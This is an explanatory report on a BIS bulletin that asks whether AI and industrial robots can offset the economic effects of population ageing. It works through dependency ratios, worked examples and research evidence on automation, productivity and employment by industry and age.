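# The BIS study of whether AI and automation can offset population ageing

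## How does an ageing population slow an economy, and how could machines help?

Central banks own the Bank for International Settlements (BIS) in Basel, which acts as their bank and gives them a place to cooperate. In *Old workers, young machines*, a BIS bulletin published in September, Rees (2026) asked whether artificial intelligence (AI) and automation can offset population ageing.

Population ageing is a rise in the share of older people, caused by fewer births and longer lives. People aged 65 and over made up 10.5% of the world's population in 2025, and the U.S. Census Bureau's *Global Older Adult Population Projected to Nearly Double by 2060* (2026) projects a share of 19.6% in 2060. Ageing is further along in the 38 mostly rich countries of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). Bassanini, Farchy and colleagues (2025) report in the OECD's yearly *Employment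 Outlook* that women there had about 3.4 children on average until the mid-1960s and have about 1.5 now, and that life expectancy at birth has risen by 20 years since 1950. Governments can do little about this quickly, because a child born today will not start work for 20 years or more and until then adds to the number of people whom others support.

Population ageing often comes with an older or smaller workforce, but not always. Australia's population is ageing while its pool of potential workers grows. The OECD's *Demographic old-age to working-age ratio* projects that the number of Australians aged 20 to 64 will rise by about 20% between 2024 and 2064. A workforce can also age without shrinking. Between 1980 and 2023, the share of 55- to 64-year-olds in the OECD's working-age population (people aged 20 to 64) grew by about half. Bassanini and colleagues expect little further rise in most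 countries over the next quarter-century. The average worker may still get older if more people work past 65, but in many rich countries much of the ageing of the workforce has already happened, and the shrinking is still to come. Bassanini and colleagues project that the OECD's working-age population will fall by 8% between 2023 and 2060, and Korea's by 46%.

The usual measure of an older population is the old-age dependency ratio, which is the number of people aged 65 and over divided by the working-age population. For the OECD as a whole it was 19% in 1980 and 31% in 2023, and the projection for 2060 is 52%. In other words, there were about three people of working age for each older person in 2023, and there will be about two. (The OECD's *Rapidly ageing populations will continue to put pressure on pension systems* (2025) has the ratio at 52 per 100 already in 2050. The OECD's pension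 figures give every country equal weight, large or small, so the two series do not mix.)

Countries are ageing at very different rates. Korea today has slightly fewer older people for every 100 of working age than the United States, 29 against 31. The OECD expects the number to reach 85 in Korea and 43 in the United States by 2054. Over the same period, it expects Japan to go from 55 to 80 and Israel from 24 to 30. These projections depend on assumptions about births and migration, and forecasters differ. For Italy and Spain in 2050, Eurostat's population figures give a ratio 10 percentage points lower than those of the United Nations.

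The ratio is also weak because it classifies people by age, regardless of whether they work. It counts a nurse who works at 67 as a dependant and a 30-year-old without a job as support. To see how ageing affects an economy, one also has to consider who works.

### The arithmetic of output per person

Output per person is the product of three factors:

output per person = output per worker × share of working-age people who work × working-age share of the population

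This identity holds in every country and every year because the number of workers and the number of working-age people cancel out when the factors are multiplied. The second factor is the number of workers of any age divided by the working-age population, so later retirement raises it. Ageing affects the third factor most directly.

A hypothetical town of 1,000 people has 650 of working age. If 80% of them work and each worker produces $100,000 of output a year, the town's 520 workers produce $52 million, or $52,000 per person. If the working-age share then falls from 65% to 58.5% and nothing else changes, the town has 585 people of working age and 468 workers. Output falls to $46.8 million and output per person falls 10% to $46,800. To get back to $52,000 per person, each worker has to produce $111,111, which is 11.1% more. The increase is larger than 10% because it has to come from fewer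 workers. Spread over 20 years, that is about 0.53% a year, on top of any growth the town would have had anyway.

The second factor also changes, and this usually reduces the effect of ageing. Younger generations of women work more than their mothers did, and many people retire later. Bassanini and colleagues multiply the second and third factors to get the share of the whole population that works, which they project will fall from 48.1% in 2023 to 46.2% in 2060. The fall would be 1.6 percentage points larger if younger generations were not more attached to work. The European Commission's *Long-term labour market implications of demographic changes in the EU* (2026) describes the same pattern in newer projections for the European Union, where the population is projected to peak at 453 million in 2029. More women and older people are expected to work, but this will make up for only part of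 the decline in the working-age population. Andre, Gal and Schief (2024), in *Enhancing productivity and growth in an ageing society*, reached a similar conclusion about longer working lives across the OECD.

The projected fall in the share of the population that works, from 48.1% to 46.2%, takes only about 0.1 percentage points a year off growth in output per person. Yet Bassanini and colleagues project that this growth will slow from 1.0% a year in 2006–19 to 0.6% a year in 2024–60, even if output per worker keeps growing at the same rate. Most of the slowdown occurs because the share of people in work was rising in 2006–19, which raised growth, and ageing stops that rise before it causes a fall. Output per person in 2060 is projected to be 14% lower than if the earlier employment trend had continued. The loss is much smaller if the comparison is with today's share of people in work.

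Some evidence suggests that a shrinking number of potential workers harms an economy more than the identity implies. The economics blog post *Where the prime-age population goes, so goes the economy* (2025) discusses a study by Charles Kenny and George Yang of the Center for Global Development, who compared countries where the population aged 15 to 65 was growing with countries where it was falling. A falling population in this age group went with lower economic growth, even after they allowed for a steady effect of that population's growth rate. But this is a correlation, and the steady effect on economic growth was statistically insignificant, so the evidence is weak.

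### Do older workers produce less?

So far output per worker has stayed fixed. Ageing could change that as well, and here the direction is much less certain.

Workers' physical strength declines over their careers, and so does their capacity to learn, especially if they seldom use it. Adults aged 60 to 65 have clearly lower literacy and problem-solving skills than those aged 25 to 29, according to the OECD (2025). Part of the gap exists because older people had less schooling, but skills also fell with age within each generation over the past decade. But older workers have experience, and many move into work that rewards it, such as management. Fewer jobs are physically demanding than in the past, and older people are healthier. In 2021, a 60-year-old in the OECD could expect 17 more years in full health. Many workers' productivity may therefore not start to fall until they are close to retirement.

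Ageing could also reduce innovation or growth through its effects on firms and markets, even if no worker becomes worse at the job. Founders of successful businesses are typically in their mid-40s, and if older people hold senior posts for longer, younger workers may have less chance to gain the experience they need to start one. Older consumers tend to keep to the products they know, which protects established firms from new ones. Older populations also spend more on services such as long-term care, where productivity grows slowly.

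Productivity rises when people leave weaker firms for stronger ones, and people do this less as they age. Of the ways ageing slows an economy, this one has the clearest estimate. The OECD estimates that it cut annual productivity growth by 0.13 percentage points between 2000 and 2019. Over 20 years that adds up to about 2.6%, nearly a quarter of the extra output per worker that the town in the example needs.

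Ageing can also raise output per worker. People who expect a long retirement save more, and those savings can pay for more equipment per worker. A shortage of labour also gives firms a reason to buy machines. Bassanini and colleagues consider the net effect of ageing on productivity ambiguous. However, Aiyar, Ebeke and Shao (2016), in *The Impact of Workforce Aging on European Productivity*, found that an ageing workforce lowers growth in output per worker in Europe. It does so mainly through total factor productivity, the part of output that the quantities of labour and capital do not explain. This finding is a reason to treat the 11.1% in the example as a minimum in Europe, but it covers only that continent and predates current AI, so it does not prove that every older workforce is less productive.

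### Automation and augmentation

Machines and software can raise output per worker through automation, which means doing tasks that people did before, and augmentation, which means helping workers do more or better work without replacing them. *Artificial intelligence and human capital*, another BIS bulletin, by Bell, Gadanecz and colleagues, makes this distinction for central banks, where "AI copilots" add to the skills of the staff, while "AI agents" carry out specific tasks and can replace human roles.

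In the town, either route could close the gap. Under automation, machines take over 52 of the original 520 jobs, and the 468 remaining workers fill the rest. Under augmentation, machines instead help each of the 468 workers produce 11.1% more. Output is $52 million in both cases, leaving aside what the machines cost.

The two routes have different requirements. Automation helps in this sum only if machines take over the jobs that nobody is left to fill, or if the workers they replace can move into those jobs. Suppose software replaces bank clerks but the vacancies are for nurses. The town then needs reallocation, meaning the movement of workers between firms, occupations or industries, but a 58-year-old clerk is unlikely to retrain as a nurse. If the clerk retires instead, the second factor of the identity falls and part of the gain is lost. This is a real danger because automation and digitalisation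 have historically hurt older workers more than others, according to *AI and the Future of Work in an Aging Economy* (2025). This danger is also why Rees's answer depends on which industries are ageing.

Augmentation avoids the problem of moving people, but it needs workers who are able and willing to use the tools. It might also raise the second factor, if a machine that does the lifting lets someone stay in a job for a few more years. Whether a technology automates or augments also depends on whether one looks at a task or a job. For example, software that writes up a doctor's notes automates that task but augments the doctor's work as a whole.

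Industrial robots and AI software do different tasks, so they are likely to affect workers of different ages. An industrial robot is a programmable machine, usually an arm, that welds, paints, lifts or assembles, mostly in factories. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2021), in *Demographics and Automation*, argue that ageing makes such machines more attractive because it creates a shortage of middle-aged workers, who specialise in manual production tasks. AI software works with text, images and data, and does office tasks such as drafting letters, answering customers and writing computer code. Evidence about robots in car plants is therefore a poor guide to what AI will do in an insurance company, and vice versa. AI can also control robots, which may eventually blur the distinction, but most research on ageing covers the two separately.

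A further difficulty with AI is that much of the research measures exposure rather than use. An AI exposure score estimates how much of a job's work AI could do or change. Researchers typically break an occupation into tasks, rate each task by whether AI could perform it or speed it up, and add up the ratings. If a job has ten equally important tasks, and AI could do three alone and help with two more, its exposure is 50%. The OECD working paper *A potential boost from AI in ageing societies* splits exposure into automation and augmentation, which in this example would be 30% and 20%. The split matters because a single score of 50% could describe a job that is about to disappear or one that is about to become more productive.

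Even a good score doesn't measure whether any employer has bought the software, what it costs, whether the law allows its use or whether customers accept it. Scores also go out of date, because a rating of what AI could do in 2023 doesn't cover later improvements.

### What would it mean to offset ageing?

The claim that machines can offset ageing has no definite meaning until the loss they would make up for is specified. If the town's population also shrinks, from 1,000 to 950, and each worker now produces $111,111, output per person returns to $52,000 and living standards recover on average. But total output is only $49.4 million, 5% less than before. To restore that as well, each worker would have to produce 17% more than at the start. Output per person is the better measure of residents' living standards, but total output also matters if the town has a fixed debt to repay.

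Neither measure covers every worry about an ageing population. A hospital can lack nurses in a country where output per person is rising quickly. Tax revenue can grow more slowly than output if the gains from machines go to owners who pay less tax on them than workers pay on wages. The OECD and Rees may therefore both be right, though they seem to disagree. The OECD is writing about filling jobs when it calls AI no "silver bullet" for a lack of human workers, in the editorial to its 2025 *Employment Outlook*. Rees is more hopeful about machines, but he is writing about the "macroeconomic consequences" of ageing, which could mean total output, output per person or both.

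## What did the BIS study find?

Rees concludes that AI and robots could offset the macroeconomic effects of an ageing workforce, but that this depends on which industries are ageing. Machines most easily replace workers in industries with younger staff, such as finance. Agriculture and health employ many people and have older staff, and machines can take over less of their work. This account relies on the bulletin's published summary, which gives no figures, countries or method.

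The BIS describes its Bulletins as "short, topical notes". Staff members write most of them, and the views are the authors' own. Rees heads central bank cooperation in the bank's Monetary and Economic Department and, according to the BIS, previously ran macroeconomic modelling at the Reserve Bank of Australia. That experience makes his conclusion more credible, but the conclusion does not commit the BIS or its member central banks to anything.

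Aldasoro, Gambacorta and colleagues (2026) had already judged, in the July BIS bulletin *AI and the global economy*, that AI's effect on productivity was potentially large but uncertain, and would differ between industries and countries. Rees links these differences to age. Uneven gains are a bigger problem if machines help least in the industries where most people are about to retire.

His claim is about what machines could do, which is weaker than a forecast. The comparison between industries also leaves out augmentation. Software that lets each nurse care for more patients would ease a staff shortage even where machines can replace few nurses.

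### An example with 100 jobs

A hypothetical example shows why it matters which industries are ageing. Suppose an economy has 100 jobs, 20 in offices and 80 in care and farming. Two office workers and 14 care and farm workers retire, and nobody replaces them. Machines can do 30% of the office work and 5% of the care and farm work.

| | Offices | Care and farming | Whole economy |
|---|---|---|---|
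| Jobs at the start | 20 | 80 | 100 |
| Workers who retire | 2 | 14 | 16 |
| Jobs that machines can do | 6 | 4 | 10 |
| Result | 4 workers too many | 10 workers too few | 6 workers too few |

The last column shows the best case, in which all four spare office workers move into care or farming. If none of them move, ten care and farming jobs stay empty and the four office workers have no work.

The size of the industries matters a great deal because those with less scope for automation are also large employers. Machines can do 30% of the work in offices and only 5% in care and farming, but offices have so few jobs that automation frees only two more workers there than in care and farming. If the economy had 50 jobs of each kind, machines could do the work of 17.5, more than enough to make up for 16 retirements.

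Better office software would not solve the problem by itself. If machines could do 60% of office work instead of 30%, they could do 16 jobs in total, enough to match the number of people who retired. But care and farming would still be ten people short, while offices would have ten too many. Unless workers changed industries, machines would have to do 17.5% of the work in care and farming to fill the gap there, three and a half times as much as in the example.

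With the original percentages, but with six of the 16 retirees coming from offices and ten from care and farming, offices have exactly the staff they need and the other industries lack six. The economy is still six workers short, but nobody has to change industry. In this example, the ages of the workers in each industry affect how many people must change industry to reach the best case, but not the best case itself.

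Rees's condition therefore matters most where workers find it hard to change occupation. Changing is easier for the young than for older clerks, and a school-leaver who would once have joined a bank might train as a nurse instead. Much of the shift could happen this way, as offices hire fewer young people and hospitals hire more. It would be slow, because nurses take years to train, and hospitals would have to offer pay and conditions that attract them.

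The same problem arises in any comparison of totals. The Oxford Institute of Population Ageing's *Can we Expect AI to Make up for the Labour Force Shortages* pairs a World Economic Forum estimate that AI puts 85 million jobs at risk with the prospect of a smaller labour force in many countries. Even if the two numbers matched, they would show only the best case, because people who lose their jobs may not be able to do the vacant ones.

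### Is finance young and easy to automate?

The Tony Blair Institute's *The impact of AI on the labour market* independently supports the view that finance is easier to automate. The institute expects most of AI's time savings to come from software for mental work, because machines for physical work cost more. It therefore rates administrative jobs as more exposed, along with banking and finance, where plentiful data make it easier to train AI models. It rates skilled trades and construction as less exposed because they involve complex manual work. These estimates of exposure to AI don't measure how much banks use it or what conventional robots could do.

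The age of the workforce in finance is less straightforward, because a young workforce can still be ageing quickly. In the summary, Rees ties the scope for automation to which industries "are ageing", but then compares industries with younger and older workforces. In Britain, the insurer Standard Life looked at eight industries that the government wants to grow, including financial services, digital technology and advanced manufacturing. Its report, *Counting on experience*, found that their workforce is ageing in the same way as that of the wider economy, and in many cases more so, although people often think of these industries as youthful. The finding covers the group and doesn't show whether finance itself is ageing, but if banks are ageing too, more of their retirements will be from work that software can do.

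Ageing can also cause labour shortages in industries with young workforces, because fewer births mean fewer young recruits. British hospitality, which relies on young workers, had some of the country's worst skills shortages, according to an analysis by the CIPD, the British professional body for human resources, that used population projections from 2016. One explanation was a dip in births around the turn of the century.

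In the 100-job example, offices lost only two workers because few were old enough to retire. If they also failed to find four of the young recruits they normally hire, they would be six workers short, and machines could do exactly those six jobs. Looking only at the age of existing staff can therefore understate how useful machines are in industries with young workforces.

### Farming and health care are old for different reasons

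Many of the men who work in British farming past the usual retirement age started in the 1970s, when the industry was a larger part of the economy. Fewer young people followed them. The CIPD considers this decline expected and manageable. It is more worried about health, social work and education, which also have many older workers.

The 100-job example assumes that a person or machine must do the work of everyone who retires. That is reasonable for nursing in an ageing country, where demand for care is likely to rise, but less reasonable for farming, where the workforce is old partly because the industry needs fewer people than it once did. If four of the 14 people who retired from care and farming were farm workers whose jobs were no longer needed, the shortage there would fall from ten to six before anyone moved.

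Agriculture also employs many people worldwide, but only a small percentage of workers in most rich countries. A shortage of farm workers there could raise food prices or leave crops unpicked, but would have little direct effect on the total number of workers. Health care is the stronger of Rees's two examples for rich countries because it is large there and its work is likely to grow.

### Industries and occupations

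An industry is what an employer does, such as banking or health care, and an occupation is what a worker does, such as nursing or bookkeeping. A hospital is in the health industry but employs receptionists and payroll clerks as well as nurses. AI takes over tasks, and a worker's tasks depend more on their occupation than on their industry.

The Australian Industry Group, an employers' organisation, found that Australia's workers have aged faster and further in traditional clerical jobs and industrial trades. Clerical work is also among the easiest for AI to do. If many clerks are close to retirement, employers can replace some of them with software as they leave, without dismissing anyone. This is compatible with Rees's finding, because finance can have a younger workforce than health care on average even if clerks, who work in every industry, are older than most of their colleagues.

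The industrial trades fit his argument better. The Tony Blair Institute considers skilled trades less exposed to AI, so AI software, at least, seems to have less scope to help in this rapidly ageing part of the workforce.

Figures for a whole industry can hide this. Suppose the four jobs machines can do in care and farming all belong to hospital clerks. If those four clerks are among the 14 people who retire, software takes over their work and the industry lacks ten nurses, carers and farm workers. If the clerks are too young to retire, the industry lacks 14 such workers and has four clerks too many. The table would show a shortage of ten in both cases, because it treats a clerk as able to fill a nurse's job.

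The Australian pattern is closer to the case in which the clerks retire. Fewer clerks then have to find other work, so automation is less disruptive than a comparison of industries suggests. But patients benefit little, because the hospital still has too few nurses. Rees's claim is therefore more convincing as a warning about shortages of care workers than as a description of where automation and retirement will coincide.

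*A potential boost from AI in ageing societies* finds that, within the workforce as a whole, exposure to automation is highest among the young and falls rapidly with a worker's age.

### Older workers who stay

About 10% of Australian employees were over 60 by 2026, up from 3% in the mid-1990s, according to the Australian Industry Group. Much of the ageing of the workforce comes from women staying in work longer. This raises the average age by adding workers, so it has delayed a labour shortage, though employers with many staff over 60 may face many retirements later.

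Older Australians are also more likely to work part-time, and many cut their hours before they retire, so counting retirees overstates the work that employers lose. If the 14 people who retire from care and farming in the example had each worked three days of a five-day week, their work would amount to 8.4 full-time jobs. Machines that can do the work of four full-time employees would then cover almost half of the loss instead of less than a third.

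However, it is hard for employers to time automation to match retirements. Nearly half of older workers in Australia have no clear plan for retirement, and the plans people make before 60 often turn out to be wrong. An employer who buys software to replace retiring clerks may have it years before the clerks leave, or they may leave before the software works.

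## Have ageing countries automated more, and did it protect their growth?

Rees writes about what machines could do for an ageing economy. Factories have used industrial robots for decades, so there is also a record of their effects. About 5 million robots were in use in 2025, 9% more than a year earlier, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*.

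The federation, which represents the robot industry, compares countries by robot density, the number of robots per 10,000 manufacturing workers. The densities below come from its *Robot density surges in Europe, Asia and Americas*, and the approximate numbers of robots are calculated from the country shares in its *Foreword WR 2025 Industrial Robots* (2025).

| | Robots per 10,000 manufacturing workers, 2024 | Robots in use, 2024 |
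|---|---|---|
| South Korea | 1,220 | 390,000 |
| Germany | 449 | 280,000 |
| Japan | 446 | 450,000 |
| United States | 307 | 390,000 |
| China | 166 | 2,030,000 |

South Korea, Singapore and Germany lead the federation's newest ranking, published in November (*Robot Density Highest in South Korea, Singapore and Germany*, 2026). China's rank depends heavily on how its workers are counted. In September 2025 the federation gave China a density of 567 for 2024, the third highest. It then adopted new employment figures from China's statistics bureau, and China's density dropped to 166, which ranked 22nd, although China has far more robots than any other country.

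Germany, Japan and South Korea have aged quickly, and all have more robots per worker than the United States. The speed of ageing seems to matter more than the share of old people. South Korea has four times as many robots per worker as the United States, although its old-age dependency ratio is still slightly lower.

Factors other than ageing also affect how many robots a country installs. China installed 354,000 robots in 2025, 59% of the world's total, according to Xinhua's *China remains world's largest industrial robot market* (2026). The federation expects labour shortages to keep driving demand there, but its president also credits a national robotics strategy that began ten years ago. Popa's *Europe is moving ahead more slowly* (2026) reports that installations in the European Union, which is also ageing, fell by 11% in the same year.

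### Why ageing can make robots pay

Acemoglu and Restrepo attribute the link to the work people do at different ages. In their model, workers aged up to 55, whom they call middle-aged, do production tasks such as welding, which need strength and dexterity. Older workers do support tasks, such as administration. As a population ages, production workers become scarcer and their wages rise.

A firm in the model gives a task to a machine when

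wage ÷ worker's output relative to a machine > cost of renting the machine

Suppose a robot costs $30 an hour and a welder does 90% as much in that time. At a wage of $24, matching the robot's hourly output costs $26.67 in wages, so the firm keeps the welder. If a shortage pushes the wage to $29, that cost rises to $32.22 and the robot is cheaper.

Higher wages also make it more profitable to invent such machines, because firms will pay more for them. Ageing should therefore increase both the use and the invention of robots. The effect should be largest in industries that rely on middle-aged workers and in those whose tasks are easiest to automate.

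The model doesn't predict whether the whole economy gains. Earnings usually peak when people are in their 40s, which suggests that replacing middle-aged workers with older ones reduces output per worker. The extra machines raise output per worker, and either effect could be larger.

### The evidence from 60 countries

Acemoglu and Restrepo tested these predictions with the federation's data on robots in 60 countries from 1993 to 2014. They left out Japan because the federation had changed its definition of a robot there. They measured ageing as the change from 1990 to 2025 in the ratio of people aged 56 and over to people aged 21 to 55, so a rise from 0.45 to 0.55 is 10 points of ageing. They used a United Nations forecast for 2025 because a robot lasts about 12 years, and a firm buying one has to consider whom it could hire during that time.

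The average country had 0.6 robots per thousand industrial workers at the start of the period and 3.5 at the end. The number reached 5.1 in the half of countries that were ageing faster and 1.9 in the other half. A 10-point rise in the ageing measure went with 1.6 more robots per thousand workers, compared with an average increase of about 3. Germany aged by roughly 20 points more than the United States. If the United States had had Germany's demographics, the gap in robot adoption between the two countries would have been half as large.

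Ageing alone explains about 35% of the differences between countries in robot adoption. It may account for a different share of the total number of robots, because a technology that spread equally everywhere would add robots without adding to those differences.

The correlation could also arise because robots cause ageing, if they replace workers and young people emigrate as a result. To address this, Acemoglu and Restrepo predicted each country's ageing from its birth rates between 1950 and 1984 and used only this predicted ageing in their estimate. Robots are unlikely to have influenced those birth rates. The estimated effect of ageing on automation was slightly larger than without this adjustment.

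Birth rates might still reflect a lasting national trait that also encourages the use of robots, such as attitudes to engineering. Acemoglu and Restrepo therefore compared each country with itself across two periods, 1993–2005 and 2005–14, and found a similar link between faster ageing and more robots. The link also held within industries, so car-making in ageing countries doesn't fully explain it. Ageing countries also imported more automatic welding machines relative to other equipment, but not more tractors or vending machines. This pattern fits a shortage of production workers better than a general preference for machines.

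Evidence from inside the United States is less direct. Acemoglu and Restrepo had no data on robots for local areas, so they looked at where the firms that install and maintain robots were located. Ten points more ageing raised the chance that an area had such a firm by about 6 percentage points, from an average of 20%. This result depends on using past birth rates. The simple correlation is much weaker, perhaps because people move between American towns far more easily than between countries.

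After allowing for the ratio of older to middle-aged people, neither population growth nor the share of people over 65 had any clear link with robots. The age mix of potential workers mattered rather than their number, so this research gives no reason to expect extra robots in a country whose workforce shrinks equally at all ages.

Ageing countries also supplied machines to other countries. In a country with 20 points more ageing, robots' share of industrial goods exports was roughly twice as high, and their share of patents was about 24% higher. Germany and Japan produced over 80% of the robots installed in factories worldwide in 2017. Ageing in those two countries can therefore give younger countries better robots.

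### Did output hold up?

Adding robots would not have protected growth if countries added too few or put them in the wrong places. Acemoglu and Restrepo found that, across 24 countries between 1995 and 2007, a 10-point increase in ageing was associated with 1.9% lower output per worker within industries. The margin of error was wide enough that the true effect could have been zero or a gain.

The differences between industries were much clearer. A ten-point increase in ageing raised output per worker by 16% in industries well suited to robots, such as metal products, relative to poorly suited ones, such as farming. Workers' share of income also fell in industries with more scope for automation. These results support Rees's view that the benefit depends on the industry, though they concern robots rather than AI.

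In *Secular Stagnation* (2017), Acemoglu and Restrepo compared growth in output per person across 169 countries between 1990 and 2015, measuring ageing by the ratio of people over 50 to those aged 20 to 49. Countries that aged faster did not grow more slowly. After allowing for income, population, age structure and region, a 10-point larger rise in the ratio went with about 8% higher output per person in 2015. When they used past birth rates to predict ageing, the figure was about 19%.

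Gains this large are hard to attribute to ageing itself. One possible reason is that the measure of ageing, the ratio of older to younger adults, leaves out children. When births fall, a country has fewer children per adult, so a larger share of its population can work. Output per person then rises without any new machines, while the ratio of older to younger adults also rises.

The results for rich countries are more relevant here and much weaker. Among 35 OECD members, the estimate with the same kind of controls was close to zero, but the margin of error ranges from a loss of about 6% to a gain of more than 7% for each 10 points of ageing, so a substantial loss remains possible. Using past birth rates to predict ageing gives a clear gain for the OECD too, but the prediction is weak in such a small group.

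Acemoglu and Restrepo suggest that automation cancelled the harm from ageing, and they show with a small model that this is possible. In the model, machines do a share θ of all tasks and workers do the rest. Apart from a constant, output is

Y = (K/θ)^θ × (L/(1 − θ))^(1 − θ)

where K is the amount of capital and L the number of workers. If machines do 30% of tasks and the number of workers falls by 10%, output falls by 7.1%.

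Firms can respond by giving machines more tasks. Suppose each automated task has three times as much capital as each remaining task has labour, measured in units that do the same amount of work. Output then recovers fully if the machines' share of tasks rises from 30% to about 37%, leaving aside the cost of developing the machines. If each automated task has only twice as much capital, no amount of automation fully restores output. In the model, automation can therefore offset ageing only where capital is plentiful and labour is scarce.

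The authors say their evidence is not causal and doesn't establish that robots explain why ageing didn't reduce growth. Eggertsson, Lancastre and Summers used the same data in *Aging, Output per Capita and Secular Stagnation* and found that the link between ageing and growth turned negative after 2008. They attribute this to the extra savings of ageing populations, which pay for equipment only as long as interest rates can fall far enough. When rates can't fall any further, firms don't invest all the savings, and weak demand reduces output. If they are right, robots may have had little to do with the good results before 2008.

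A rough calculation also casts doubt on robots as the main explanation, because there were too few of them in the period these studies cover to make up for the missing workers. If the ratio of older to middle-aged adults rises from 0.45 to 0.55 and the number of adults stays the same, the number of middle-aged adults falls by about 6.5%. The increase in robots associated with this change was 1.6 per thousand industrial workers. Even if each robot did the work of five people, the new robots would replace only 0.8% of the industrial workforce, and most people in rich countries work outside industry. Other automatic machines may have contributed much more, and robots are far more common now than in 2014.

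### The loss in American states

Maestas, Mullen and Powell (2023), in *The Effect of Population Aging on Economic Growth*, compared American states between 1980 and 2010 and reached a very different result. When the share of adults aged 60 and over grew by 10% in a decade, for example from 24% to 26.4%, output per person was 5.5% lower than it would otherwise have been.

The researchers also had to separate cause from correlation, because young people leave states with weak economies, which makes those states older. They took each state's age structure from at least ten years before and applied national survival rates to predict how old the state would have become if nobody had moved. Then they used this prediction in place of the state's actual ageing. The results changed little when they used age structures from 20, 30 or 40 years before.

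About a third of the loss came from fewer people in work, and the rest came from a 3.4% fall in output per hour. Hourly pay fell by nearly as much. Wage growth slowed for workers of all ages, so lower output from older workers can't be the only cause. For the country as a whole, ageing took an estimated 0.3 percentage points a year off growth in output per person between 1980 and 2010, when growth averaged 1.88%. The estimate for 2020–30 is 0.6 points a year.

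This effect is much larger than simply counting workers would suggest. It already includes the benefit of any extra machines that firms bought because their own state was ageing, so any such local response did not fully offset the effect of ageing. Maestas and colleagues found a small but statistically insignificant increase in physical capital in ageing states.

### Why countries and states give different answers

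A comparison of states can't measure benefits that all states share equally. Suppose ageing across the United States leads an engineering firm to invent a better robot, which raises output by 3% in every state. Slow-ageing states gain as much as fast-ageing ones, so the difference between them stays the same and the estimate doesn't include the 3%.

Acemoglu and Restrepo argue in a footnote to their 2017 paper that technology differs less between states than between countries, so a comparison of states will miss much of the benefit of automation. This objection is reasonable, but their later work weakens it a little. It found more robot installers in American areas that were ageing faster, which means some of the response to ageing was local, and Maestas and colleagues should have captured that part.

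Comparisons of countries have a similar weakness, since Germany and Japan export most of their robots. A more serious weakness is that countries differ in their pensions, labour laws and stage of development, any of which could affect growth at the same time as ageing. Maestas and colleagues isolate the effect of ageing better because they compare American states, which share a currency, a national pension system and most of their laws. But they can't measure how much national policy or technology offset that effect.

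Their estimate is the better guide to how much an ageing US state loses compared with a younger one. The national loss was smaller if ageing also brought new technology to every state, but neither study measures how much smaller. There is strong evidence that ageing leads factories to automate, but only weak evidence that this has protected whole economies. For rich countries, that evidence is mostly the absence of a clear loss in a small and noisy sample.

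### What robots did to jobs

Whether robots help an ageing country also depends on what happens to the workers they replace. *The Impact of Robots on Labour Market Transitions in Europe* (2022) reviews research which found that robots reduced total employment in the United States but not in Germany or Japan. This fits an extension of Acemoglu and Restrepo's model. In that extension, robots don't lower wages in countries that develop them in response to their own ageing, but they can lower wages and employment in countries that adopt them because the technology has improved elsewhere. Three countries are too few to confirm the model, though, and German and Japanese employment law could also explain the difference.

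*Robots, ICT and employment*, a March 2026 BIS working paper by Bosone, Gambacorta and colleagues, looked at how robots combine with information and communication technology (ICT), such as computers and networks. They compared 301 combinations of country and industry in Europe between 1995 and 2020, and found no significant link, on average, between robots and employment. But the link varied widely, as the table shows for a large increase in robots, about seven for every 100 workers.

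| Industry in 1995 | ICT investment | Change in yearly employment growth, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| No robots | Low | +0.2 |
| No robots | High | +0.4 |
| Some robots | Low | +0.8 |
| Some robots | High | −0.4 |

Robots were associated with job losses only in industries that already used them and also invested heavily in ICT. In industries that already had robots, the link between robots and employment became clearly negative once yearly ICT investment passed 1.4% of fixed assets, a level that only 5% of the sample reached. Bosone and colleagues suggest that an industry new to robots has to hire and train people to use them, while one that knows them well can more easily cut staff.

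These are correlations, and they may arise because growing firms both buy more robots and hire more people. Nine in ten industries in the sample added fewer than four robots per 100 workers, so an increase of seven is unusual. Germany, which has Europe's highest robot density, is not among the 20 countries in the paper's charts.

The result is mostly reassuring for workers but more mixed for an ageing country, because an industry that adds both robots and staff doesn't free up workers for hospitals or care homes. It may even compete with them for recruits. Such an industry can still raise output per person.

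### From factory robots to AI in offices

The industry results are probably the most useful evidence here for thinking about AI. Ageing raised productivity most in industries where machines could do the work, and there is no obvious reason to expect a different pattern with software.

The link between ageing and adoption is less likely to carry over to AI, because a shortage of welders, for example, gives an insurance company no reason to buy AI. Acemoglu and Restrepo found that ageing countries did not import more computers relative to other equipment, or take out a larger share of computer-related patents. In their model, ageing even makes it less attractive to automate support work, because older workers do that work and become more plentiful. Real offices also employ many young people, so the model's result is not a forecast.

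Firms in young and old countries alike are adopting AI, mainly because it has improved. In Acemoglu and Restrepo's model, robots that spread because the technology has improved can reduce wages and employment. The model's result that automation does not lower wages applies only when a country's own ageing causes the automation. If the same logic applies to AI, firms in an ageing country won't necessarily use it in the jobs that are hardest to fill.

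AI may also spread at a different pace from robots. At the time of their study, an industrial robot cost between $50,000 and $120,000, and a factory has to install and program it for a particular job. An office can subscribe to AI software and start using it the same day. The slow accumulation of robots since the 1990s is therefore a poor guide to how quickly AI will spread, although offices may still need years to reorganise their work around it.

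Bosone and colleagues found that industries with more ICT investment generally had faster employment growth. This doesn't fill the gap, because most of the industries they studied are in manufacturing and their data end in 2020, before generative AI, which writes text and code, came into wide use. They expect generative AI to replace more labour than earlier software did because it can also do some non-routine mental work.

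## Does AI replace younger or older workers?

So far AI seems to threaten young workers' jobs more than older workers'. AI could take over more of a young person's work, and employers in the United States and France have cut back most on hiring young people for jobs that AI can do. However, there are early signs that more older workers are leaving these jobs in the United States.

### Exposure at different ages

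Christophe André and Matthias Schief measured exposure by age in *A potential boost from AI in ageing societies*, the OECD paper that separates automation from augmentation. They used the Programme for the International Assessment of Adult Competencies (PIAAC), an OECD survey in which adults take literacy, numeracy and problem-solving tests and answer questions about their work. Overall exposure is highest in the middle of working life and lower at both ends.

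Exposure to automation alone falls with age, so exposure to augmentation must rise between youth and middle age. Suppose AI could automate 25% of a 25-year-old's work and help with another 20%, and could automate 15% of a 45-year-old's work and help with another 40%. The older worker then has higher overall exposure, at 55% compared with 45%, but a lower risk of replacement.

Differences in schooling and jobs between age groups explain part of the inverted U. When André and Schief control for education, occupation and country, the curve flattens but doesn't disappear, so age seems to matter even among people in the same occupation. For example, a junior accountant may spend the day entering and checking figures, while a senior one advises clients.

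The researchers' explanation is that experience tends to complement AI. Software can draft a contract using books and databases, but someone who has seen many contracts go wrong can add more to that draft than a beginner can, because they are more likely to spot a clause that will cause trouble.

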